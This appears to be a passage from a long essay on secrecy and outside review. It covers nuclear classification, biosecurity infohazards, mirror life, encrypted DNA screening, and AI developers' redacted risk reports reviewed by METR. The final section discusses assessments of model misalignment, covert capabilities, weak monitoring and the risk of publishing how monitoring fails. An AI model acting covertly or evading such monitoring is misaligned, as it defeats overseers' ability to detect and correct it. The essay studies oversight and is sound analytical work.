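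The case was also hard to defend. Some of the evidence was classified, so the editors could not see all of it or answer it in public. Warren's *Memorandum and Order* records a closed hearing in June on their request to lift the injunction. His opinion on that request was classified too, and according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the defendants were not allowed to read it.

Their best argument was that the information was already public. To prove this, they had to point to the right public sources, but a list of those sources would itself reveal the secret. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory sent Senator John Glenn such a list, and DOE classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it.

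It also emerged that a students' encyclopedia had published some of the supposedly secret data a few years earlier. The commenter on Kosoy's post suggested that people in different parts of the government have different memories of what is secret. Secret guides make such accidents more likely, because an encyclopedia editor cannot check an article against a guide she is not allowed to read.

Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to another senator. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* reports that The Press Connection, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter in full on 16 September. The government then dropped its case, an appeals court lifted the injunction, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

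DOE might have done better to follow the Commission's old rule. The article would then have appeared in the spring as one writer's theory, and foreign scientists would have had to judge it for themselves. Experts could still have recognised a good explanation without official help, so publication would have carried some risk. But the lawsuit delayed the article by only about six months, and it confirmed Morland's work and led other people to publish the same secret.

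### A review by people with clearances

The Department of Energy thoroughly reviewed the guides in the 1990s, after Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began a campaign for openness. Its *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) describes how seven working groups divided up more than 50 headquarters guides and examined the policy behind about 800 local ones. The chair, Albert Narath, was a former president of Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons. All working group members had clearances, because they had to study secrets to decide which ones still mattered. They also heard from the public and published a draft for comment.

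The group recommended declassifying information on 62 topics and protecting 137 others more strictly. The reasons for some of the rules it wanted to relax no longer applied. For example, the policy on computer programs dated from a time when only weapons designers had very powerful computers, but by the 1990s many other research centres had them. Some information about the Army's programme for small nuclear power plants was still classified, although the programme had no plants in use or under development.

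Other rules had never been consistent with each other. Almost everything about processing tritium, a form of hydrogen, was classified at the sites that produced it for weapons, while the guides for fusion research had essentially declassified many of the same areas. The group called this a major inconsistency. Someone who read both sets of guides could have noticed it, but reviewers who see only the guides for their own field, as reviewers did in 1946, would struggle to.

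Secrecy also caused practical problems. Some guides classified the mere fact that a material was connected with a particular site, which greatly complicated waste disposal and reporting. The group found it hard even to follow these rules literally.

The Navy's reactor programme reviewed its guide separately. Two laboratories each assessed all of the guide's roughly 600 topics and then compared their answers, while headquarters assessed the topics independently. The reviewers recommended declassifying or downgrading 21 items, or about 3.5% if each item was one topic. This suggests that most entries still made sense to the people who knew the subject best, but they all worked in the programme and may have shared its assumptions.

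Wellerstein observes that outside critics who join the government often adapt to its secrecy. The same could happen to any trusted intermediary who spends long enough among secrets. Narath's group still criticised the system. It thought the "born classified" rule encouraged officials to classify too much, and proposed that data should become Restricted Data only if the Secretary of Energy designated it. It also asked for the power to reclassify some information after release, because officials who could not undo a mistake were timid about releasing anything.

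Outsiders could check little of this work. The group could explain many of its recommendations only with classified arguments. The public version of its report omits the list of the 137 most sensitive topics and even the summary of the 62 the group wanted to declassify, so readers had to wait for the Department of Energy to act. The department later attributed a large rise in declassifications in 1998 to the review's recommendations.

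Classification guides outside the nuclear field also became outdated. *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews* (Price, 2012) describes a later review of 25 federal agencies, in which the government cancelled or merged 869 of 3,103 guides, more than a quarter. Reviewers with access can evidently find a lot to remove, but only if someone orders a review.

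The National Research Council's committee wanted outsiders to have a continuing role. The National Academies' *Summary of Recommendations* calls for "open policies openly arrived at," a published set of guidelines and a board of outside experts to advise on classification. For uranium enrichment, Narath's group similarly suggested that DOE keep the key technologies secret but publish unclassified definitions of them, so that the public could understand why it was withholding them.

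### Nuclear secrets and AI ideas

The commenter who brought up Morland on Kosoy's post also compared nuclear secrecy with secrecy in AI. The basic theory of nuclear weapons is fairly simple, and the hardware is the hard part. In AI, the commenter thought, the hard part is knowing what to do, so security would depend much more on keeping knowledge secret. But AI is a broad, noisy field, and a dangerous idea may go unnoticed among thousands of papers.

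Building a nuclear weapon takes materials and factories as well as knowledge, and newspaper readers still had neither when the secret of the hydrogen bomb was printed. DOE's review group accepted that classification could delay a country's first nuclear weapon but not prevent it, and governments can also restrict the materials. An AI idea that works on an ordinary computer has no such second barrier.

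The comparison is weaker for ideas that need a lot of computing power. Early on, only well-funded organisations had enough of it to imitate GPT-3. The invented researcher's training method is more worrying because it reduces the computing power everyone needs.

AI ideas are easier to hide only while nobody is looking for them. Morland and the Argonne physicists found most of what they needed in scattered public sources, without AI systems to read for them. The commenter similarly argued that keeping a secret depends largely on nobody suspecting it exists.

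DOE's review group also distinguished between kinds of information by how well secrecy can protect them. Rivals can discover a scientific fact by studying nature, so secrecy only delays them, whereas a military plan can stay secret as long as nobody leaks or steals it. The group thought that breakthroughs might stay secret longer than results from steady progress along an established line of research, which supports Kosoy's decision to score originality. A list of ingredients contains both kinds of information. Rivals may discover on their own that learning after training is the main obstacle to AGI, but they will learn that the institute believes this only if somebody reveals it.

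An AI institute has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act and cannot take a magazine to court. If an outsider publishes an item from its list, it can follow the Commission's old rule of refusing to comment. This works only if it also stays silent about wrong guesses, because if it corrects those, readers will learn to treat its silence as confirmation.

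## Biology: a published warning and a hidden list

Researchers who work on preventing catastrophic pandemics often have no guide to what should be kept secret, unlike officials with a clearance, who can look up whether a nuclear fact is secret. Some of these researchers treat even an estimate of the danger as an infohazard. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* (2023) complained about the results. The post appeared on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Its author, Nadia, held a scholarship from Open Philanthropy, the funder whose caution the post partly criticised.

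Nadia wrote that senior people disagree about what counts as an infohazard and struggle to explain particular judgements, because the explanations might spread. Open Philanthropy's staff controlled most routes into the field and were cautious even compared with other experts, but they had little time for private conversations. Newcomers couldn't learn the staff's reasoning well enough to copy or criticise it, so they deferred to the staff. A researcher who read a draft of Nadia's post described a "gospel" of a few approved ideas, and was tired of being asked whether to work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light.

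Deference also affects how people choose between causes. To compare the risk from pandemics with the risk from AI, people need to know how an engineered pandemic might cause extinction, which experts won't discuss. Some experts publish estimates without the details. One commenter cited the philosopher Toby Ord's guess of a 3% existential risk from engineered pathogens over a century, while the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of an existential biological catastrophe at around 0.1%. In a forecasting tournament, skilled generalists put the extinction risk from engineered pathogens at about a seventh of the risk from nuclear war, while subject experts put it at nearly twice the nuclear risk. Outsiders can see that the two groups' ratios differ by a factor of 13, but they can't compare the scenarios each group had in mind.

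Advocates have the same difficulty with governments. Nadia's example was a stockpile of powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people. At $500 each, they would cost $40 billion. They last about five years, so the stockpile would cost $8 billion a year before storage. To justify this, an advocate has to show that a future pandemic could be far worse than any so far and that ordinary masks would not be enough, but has to hide the details that would persuade an official. According to one of Nadia's mentors, this secrecy had already made people outside EA suspicious.

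### The replies

One commenter advised advocates to use the least hazardous argument that supports a policy. Natural pandemics are reason enough to stockpile basic equipment, and the risk of a laboratory accident is reason enough to develop better respirators. Very few policies require discussing deliberate attacks. The advice is practical, but the public arguments, though true, may not support the full request. If natural pandemics and accidents justify 10 million respirators and the advocate asks for 80 million, a careful official will notice the gap, as Soviet analysts did with the case for the Space Shuttle.

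The head of biosecurity grants at another funder, Effective Giving, thought infohazards explained only part of the field's opacity. Other causes, such as the time it takes to write things up and worries about donors and public relations, are easier to remove. The field could also discuss safer subjects openly, such as how to maintain the norm against biological weapons. But the grantmaker added that the question of what is safe to discuss "itself may be infohazardous," the problem Kosoy had raised about AI three years earlier.

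Nadia suggested a manual, a hotline for newcomers and a closed forum. Tessa Alexanian and Chris Bakerlee had already written a short guide for reading groups. Alexanian replied that some colleagues she respected would object to it. Some wanted explicit rules where the guide recommended talking to people. Others thought that urging caution drew attention to the existence of dangerous information, and still others thought it encouraged too much deference. Nadia complained that the guide didn't cover blogs, shared documents or conversations with AI chatbots.

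Experts still disagree about how openly to discuss biological threats. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, one expert wants more open discussion to reduce the risks, while another wants people to handle information sensitively to support diplomacy. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argued that biology's existing security measures are poorly suited to hazardous information, which increasingly matters more than hazardous materials. Since then, one group has published its analysis of a danger, and another has built a way to use a list of dangers without revealing it.

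### Mirror life: from private doubts to a public warning

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms make their DNA from right-handed building blocks and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse both. It could not evolve from existing life, so somebody would have to build it. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, because recognition depends heavily on molecular shape. They could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

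The basic worry had been public for decades. Ornes (2026) traces it in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* to chemists at Purdue University, who raised it briefly after another team made the first mirror-image protein in 1992. Few biologists took it seriously. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. Kate Adamala, later the first author of the warning, shared in the resulting grants of about $4 million. John Glass, who also attended, recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was present.

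Around the same time, Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biosecurity risks, including this one. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had made a mistake. Relman then asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew, and none of them could reassure him.

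By early 2024 a growing group was asking experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would be an existential threat. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first saw no problem, since the body can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered how the body first detects an invader, because many of those earlier steps depend on handedness. Bostrom and colleagues had recommended pooling information before anyone acts alone, and the group did this for almost three years. It could recruit critics by speciality because it told them the whole argument.

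Zimmer (2024) reported in The New York Times that Adamala and her colleagues gave up their work on mirror cells because of these conversations. Before publishing, members of the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, research funders, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore. Glass said they had reached the Chinese government only indirectly, and that they were "trying to not blindside anybody." Zadeh recounts in *The Doomsday Organism* (2026) that Glass also told a security committee of synthetic biologists, under embargo, a few weeks before publication. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published the warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report.

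### Why the group published

The technical report concedes that drawing attention to something destructive, as publication would, isn't always the best way to deal with a threat. One reason it gives for publishing anyway is that well-meaning scientists were likely to build mirror bacteria eventually unless warned. Private warnings could not reach everyone who might contribute, especially as the work drew on several fields whose members knew little about one another's progress.

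The second reason concerns misuse. To succeed within a decade, a project would need many skilled scientists, a large budget and years of work, on the scale of the Human Genome Project. A malicious group could hardly do this alone, but it could benefit from the work of legitimate laboratories. The warning would cut off much of that help and give the group little it could use soon. Publishing early also made sense because the technical barriers will fall as science advances.

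The *Science* article names things that nobody should make, including a complete mirror genome, because a rule has to specify what it forbids. These are ingredients in the same sense as the items on Kosoy's list. Adamala even told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that she could list the advances a mirror cell still requires. But the *Science* article contains no recipe for a mirror organism, partly because nobody has one, and it doesn't say which kind would be most dangerous, a question Esvelt considers one of the main remaining uncertainties.

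Sebastian Oehm, another co-author, told BBC Science Focus that building mirror life would take "both the ingredients and the recipe." The group judged that naming the ingredients did little harm while the recipe was missing. George Church, also a co-author, sounded less comfortable. He told Harvard Magazine that somebody sufficiently mischievous could already start from what scientists had published.

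### Critics who could read the argument

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones and struggle to find food. Many of the authors had considered the food problem too, but came to believe that there were enough nutrients without handedness, which mirror bacteria could use as easily as natural ones do. Ellington doesn't think they have dealt with the problem seriously enough. Other critics point out that some sugars on the surface of microbes already come in both forms, and that the immune system can recognise both.

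These objections address particular steps in the argument, and a biologist who has never met Esvelt or Relman can weigh them. Experiments with mirror molecules could reduce the uncertainty, but some will remain because nobody can test a whole mirror organism without making one. Adamala and colleagues suggested that such research be open and international.

Ellington also objected to raising the alarm so early, comparing it to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, called mirror life a "doomsday scenario" that distracts from measurable threats. Sarah Carter, a biosafety consultant, welcomed the warning because it started the discussion before the technology existed.

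The sponsor may also have influenced the choice of subject. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that continues the group's work. Zadeh connects the funder's interest to longtermism, a view on which even a small risk of extinction matters enormously because so many people could live in the future. A reader who distrusts that view can still check the immunology, whereas Taylor's colleague could not check the AI organisation's reasons because it kept them secret.

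The hardest dispute is over where research should stop. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has spent a decade working towards a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that makes proteins in a cell. A mirror ribosome might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can. Zhu sees a fundamental gap between a mirror ribosome and a living organism, and has warned against hasty bans. Adamala sees the ribosome as the natural place to stop, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Glass said a mirror ribosome would change the usual estimate that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away.

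Zhu would give the ribosome the lowest score on Kosoy's scale of progress, and Adamala would probably give it a higher one. The senior colleague at the invented institute has to make the same kind of judgement about a training method, but makes it alone. Zhu, Adamala and Glass can argue about the ribosome in front of other specialists, including people who want to build it.

### What followed by late 2026

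By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for measures to prevent the creation of mirror life. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board asked scientists to define clear red lines. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charities said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe.

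None of this forces a laboratory to stop. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, said that a real halt needs "something with teeth," and looked to funders and journals to provide it. She recalled that when the US government lifted a pause on some experiments with dangerous pathogens in 2017, many papers came out at once, as if the work had continued during the pause. Many of the scientists were expecting to discuss red lines at a conference in Singapore in September 2026. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still described the policy discussions as emerging and explained the basic facts to officials new to the subject.

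The warning attracted less public attention than some had feared or hoped. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth expected an outcry and was shocked when there was none. At a large synthetic biology event in Paris in October 2025, most of the audience at the only talk on mirror life had heard little or nothing about it. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about attention hazards, but a few capable readers could matter more than a large audience, as may have been the case with the early scaling curves.

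The warning also gave people in biosecurity a worst case they could discuss in public. A newcomer can now use it to examine how a biological catastrophe might happen and whether a proposed policy would help. This public example doesn't show whether the threats that experts still keep private are as serious.

### Checking a list without reading it

People can't guard against some dangers without naming them precisely. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and many check each order against a list of hazardous sequences. According to the Institute for Progress's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members, roughly 80% of the industry, check orders against a shared database of regulated pathogens. If an order matches, the company assesses it and releases it if the match was a false alarm. *More Than Just A,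 T, C, and G*, an introduction to screening, notes that deciding whether a match is a false alarm can be difficult.

Dangerous orders are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most flagged orders are harmless. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten orders in a million are dangerous, and the check catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers then have about 10,000 orders to examine, of which about one in a thousand is dangerous. At half an hour per order, this takes about 5,000 hours. If the check wrongly flags only 0.01%, reviewers have about 110 orders and need about 55 hours. SecureDNA, a project that built an automated screening system, said the cost of human review had deterred some companies from screening at all.

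SecureDNA also identified a problem with public lists. If researchers add a newly discovered threat to a public list, they point it out to anyone who wants to cause harm, but if they leave it off, nobody screens for it. An encrypted list avoids this choice. Customers' orders need protection too, because they may contain trade secrets that the people who keep the list shouldn't see.

A small calculation shows how both sides can keep their secrets. The company's software turns a stretch of the ordered sequence into a number, here 3. All later results are remainders after division by 23.

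1. The company picks a random number, 4, and computes 3^4 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12. It sends only the 12.
2. A server with a secret key, 7, computes 12^7, which leaves 16, and sends that back. It can't tell what the 12 stands for, because other starting numbers give 12 with other random choices.
3. The company removes its mask by computing 16^3, which leaves 2. (The 3 undoes the 4 because 4 × 3 = 12, and the powers here repeat every 11 steps, so a power of 12 is the same as a power of 1.)
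4. The result equals 3^7, the "fingerprint" of the sequence under the secret key. The hidden list contains only such fingerprints. If 2 is among them, the system flags the order.

The company can't learn the key, and it never reveals the sequence to the server. The real system uses very large numbers and divides the key among several servers, so that no single server can produce fingerprints. Without a secret key, anyone with a copy of the list could fingerprint published genomes and look for matches. Because of the key, they have to send queries to the system, which limits how many they can make.

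### Who corrects a hidden list?

Encryption hides the list but doesn't improve it. The consortium maintains its own database, and SecureDNA's curators decide what goes on the encrypted one. They also predict which altered sequences would work like known hazards, and companies that use the system have to trust their judgement.

Customers will find many of the false alarms, because someone whose harmless order is delayed has a reason to complain. SecureDNA also has an exemption procedure, so a laboratory with permission to work on a listed sequence can still order it. But no customer will complain that the list is missing something. Outside experts could suggest additions in confidence, but they can't review the whole list without seeing it. Conjecture's policy has the same weakness, because employees could dispute the rules but not the pattern of decisions.

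Outsiders can still examine how the system works. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* found structural weaknesses in its design that could be identified without knowing what was on the list. The main criteria behind DES proved sound after years of secrecy, but a list of biological hazards needs regular additions, so its users can't wait years to find out whether it is sound.

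### Would either approach work for AI?

The mirror life group could expect most people able to build a mirror organism to stop once they understood the danger, as several of its own members had. They gave up little, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. An AI institute that published its ingredient list would be warning companies that want to build AGI and expect to profit from it. If the institute named learning after training as the last major obstacle, some of those companies would put more researchers on the problem.

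Suppose there is a 20% chance that well-meaning laboratories will cause a catastrophe, and a warning would halve it. Publishing the warning is then worthwhile unless it adds more than ten percentage points of risk from everyone else. For mirror life, few others could act on the information for years. In AI, the laboratories that read the warning might respond by going faster, so the risk from them could rise instead of falling.

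The group also had time to consult privately for 34 months, which was reasonable for a technology at least a decade away. If Cottier was right that even the GPT-3 paper saved Google and DeepMind only about six months, rivals could rediscover an AI result long before such a consultation ended.

An institute could still test its list the way the group tested its argument. It could ask a few specialists from different fields to prove the list wrong, including people who had hoped to build what the institute feared. It could also publish its reasons for thinking AGI dangerous without saying how to build it, as many alignment researchers already do. But the researcher at the invented institute could not tell from those reasons whether her training method is safe to publish.

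SecureDNA's approach is harder to transfer to AI because it depends on matching strings of letters, which a machine can do without understanding them. The same AI idea can appear as an equation, a page of code or a remark about the immune system. The fingerprints of these versions would have nothing in common, so somebody would have to understand the idea to match them.

Even in biology, checking research against a list is reaching its limits. *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Tucholski, 2026) argues that oversight based on sequences and organisms fits synthetic cells badly, because these range from simple mixtures that can't reproduce to systems with their own genomes. It recommends that reviewers consider what a system does, what it is for and where people will use it. Answering these questions takes the kind of judgement an AI reviewer would also need.

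An AI system could supply some of that judgement. An institute could give it the secret list, let researchers submit descriptions of their work, and have it return only a verdict. But a list of research obstacles is much easier to guess than a list of sequences. A 50-letter stretch of DNA has about 10^30 possible forms, so a random guess will practically never match. An expert could probably list 200 plausible obstacles to AGI in an afternoon and submit an invented result on each. The verdicts would reveal most of the secret list, as a human reviewer's could, so the institute would have to guard access to the AI reviewer almost as closely as the list.

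## AI developers' risk reports: outside reviewers who see what is withheld

Leading AI developers now publish long arguments that their systems are acceptably safe, but withhold some of the evidence. Readers of these arguments are in much the same position as the researcher at the invented institute, who heard that her method was dangerous but not why. Some developers show the withheld evidence to an outside reviewer, who then publishes a verdict, much as the Senate committee did for DES.

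Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has documented this arrangement most fully. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low."

Anthropic has published its criteria for redacting these reports. Its 2025 pilot report said the company would remove text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without a comparable public benefit. Anthropic's 2026 report on a model called Mythos Preview repeated both criteria in nearly the same words. Disclosing these criteria reveals no secret, but applying the second requires the company to weigh its own interests against the public's.

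Someone else could check how a developer weighs what to withhold. In 2025 Anthropic asked an internal team and METR to comment on whether its redactions were appropriate. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. But in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerned the February 2026 report, METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

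### METR's verdict on misalignment

The misalignment section of the August report rests on eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at acting unnoticed. Others are that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most remaining misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

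Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

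The reason the risk is low matters as much as the verdict itself. If good safeguards keep it low, a somewhat more capable model may be safe too. But if it is low only because current models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the verdict no longer holds once a new model is capable of causing one.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

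In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of its model, but METR faulted the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no," a mistake that is hard to catch from a summary alone.

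### What a reader can learn from a verdict

As with Carol, the intermediary in Taylor's argument, a reviewer's agreement is weak evidence if the reviewer would probably have agreed even if the conclusion were wrong. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk, so its agreement should raise readers' confidence only modestly.

The remark about monitoring is more informative, because readers learn from it in which direction the public version is misleading, which they could otherwise only guess. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, trusted much of the August document, but only by presuming that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst of it.

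The public version of a risk report can be too optimistic even if the company redacts it honestly. An exact description of how monitoring failed may help someone evade it, while a description of how it succeeded is usually harmless, so a careful editor will remove more failures than successes. An outside reviewer can correct this by saying that the hidden examples are worse than the visible ones, without revealing how to evade the monitoring.

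Readers also need to know whether the company could have stopped the reviewer from saying so. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it. METR reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes, none of them to the conclusions.

An unused veto still affects how readers should interpret silence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's monitoring is poor. A reviewer who has seen the hidden evidence would publish a warning 60% of the time if it is poor and 15% of the time if it is good. A warning raises the reader's estimate to 63%. If the reviewer is free to speak and publishes none, the estimate falls to 17%. But if the company would quietly suppress half of all warnings, silence lowers it only to 24%. (All these numbers are invented.)

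### More access and more redactions

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It said it could not share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information." *Anthropic Gives Six People at the Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026), a Japanese news report, added that the six could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over what they published.

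The first results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

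The October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, was published in full, while the published November assessment omitted most of its best evidence. This is probably because METR had seen much more by November. Reviewers who spend time inside a company learn much more that rivals would want to know than reviewers who only read a report.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Kosoy gives essentially the same reason for keeping a model of AI research secret. To judge the danger of AI speeding up research, METR had to learn which parts AI speeds up and by how much. Another developer could use the same knowledge to decide what to automate next.

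METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered. Taylor and Vaniver had argued in 2019 over the same regress, in which a description of what is withheld may itself have to be withheld. METR openly stated that the gaps existed and how much they mattered, stopping the regress about where Taylor would have.

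METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. This weakens the case for relying on one reviewer. A single honest person can report what clear evidence shows, but readers would want several groups with different assumptions to examine ambiguous evidence, and every additional group makes a leak more likely.

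In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D. Outsiders can argue about where such a threshold should be, but they need facts from inside the company to say whether a model has crossed it. A published threshold therefore gives them limited control unless someone independent can check those facts.

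### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Anthropic chose METR and is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It wants its evaluators to have expertise and to be independent, which includes not holding shares in the company they evaluate.

METR is more financially independent of the companies it reviews than an auditor paid by its clients. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, a regulator.

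But reviewers can also depend on developers in ways that don't involve money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

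The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, which improve METR's access and its freedom to publish. The terms don't resolve the objection about authority, because Anthropic, unlike a bank under supervision, can dismiss its reviewer. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies had influenced its choices about redactions. After its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR said that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

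METR's harsh criticism of Anthropic's evidence suggests that it is not simply doing the company a favour. However, it agreed in May, October and November that the risk was low or very low, so readers can't yet tell from its record what it would do, or what Anthropic would allow, if it concluded that the risk was high.

Sharing secrets with a reviewer also creates another way for them to leak. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within METR. Later that year, attackers stole from METR a key to some public AI models and probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

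### What the law lets developers withhold

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. As enacted, it lets them redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction permits. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

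This comes close to meeting Thompson's condition that the case for a secret should be public. A developer that cites trade secrets can't let readers assume it is protecting the public. But a developer has to describe a redaction only as far as the reason for it permits. That leaves room for the regress, since the developer may say that even the character of the redaction is too sensitive to describe. The five-year rule partly remedies this by preserving the text for a later investigation, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to read it in the meantime.

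Developers also have to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials can read them but the public can't get them through a records request.

The European Union relies more on officials. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

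Unlike METR, the AI Office does not depend on a company's goodwill for access. But its officials need the expertise to judge what they receive, which is presumably why the office pays METR for technical help. If an official and a company agree on a mistaken assessment, hardly anyone else could notice the mistake.

### Safety motives and commercial motives

Developers have published only brief criteria for withholding research, as distinct from redacting risk reports. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. This rule sorts results by subject, so staff can apply it to clear cases without a detailed list of what to withhold. It gives little help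 with a method such as RLHF, which advanced both alignment and capabilities. Employees could learn more from Conjecture's five short examples.

Google DeepMind's criteria became known mainly through the press. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that the company had tightened its vetting of papers and held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One employee said the company had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, and another paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities.

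Whether a safety motive is credible depends on what the company is hiding:

| Withheld information | Safety reason to withhold it | Commercial reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| A way around a filter against bioweapons | strong | moderate |
| A much cheaper training method | strong, if faster progress is dangerous | strong |
| A test on which a rival's model was safer | none | strong |

The third row offers the best evidence about motives, because a company that withholds such results can hardly be doing so for safety. By the employee's account, DeepMind did withhold such results at least once. Anthropic, by contrast, disclosed in August that its filters against bioweapons had not covered its contractors' conversations for about eleven months. The disclosure embarrassed the company and gave rivals nothing they could use. The Next Web considered the lapse the most serious thing in the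 document.

The second row is the hardest, and most of the redactions in METR's November assessment seem to belong there. Information that "could accelerate other AI developers" is dangerous if faster progress is dangerous, but a company also wants to keep it from competitors for commercial reasons. Both reasons for secrecy end when competitors discover the information themselves.

The company's continued use of the method it withholds does not show whether its motive is safety or profit. A company that feared only faster progress would presumably stop using the method. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei argues that a responsible company raises standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier. Someone who believes this would keep the method secret and use it, as would someone who only wanted the profits.

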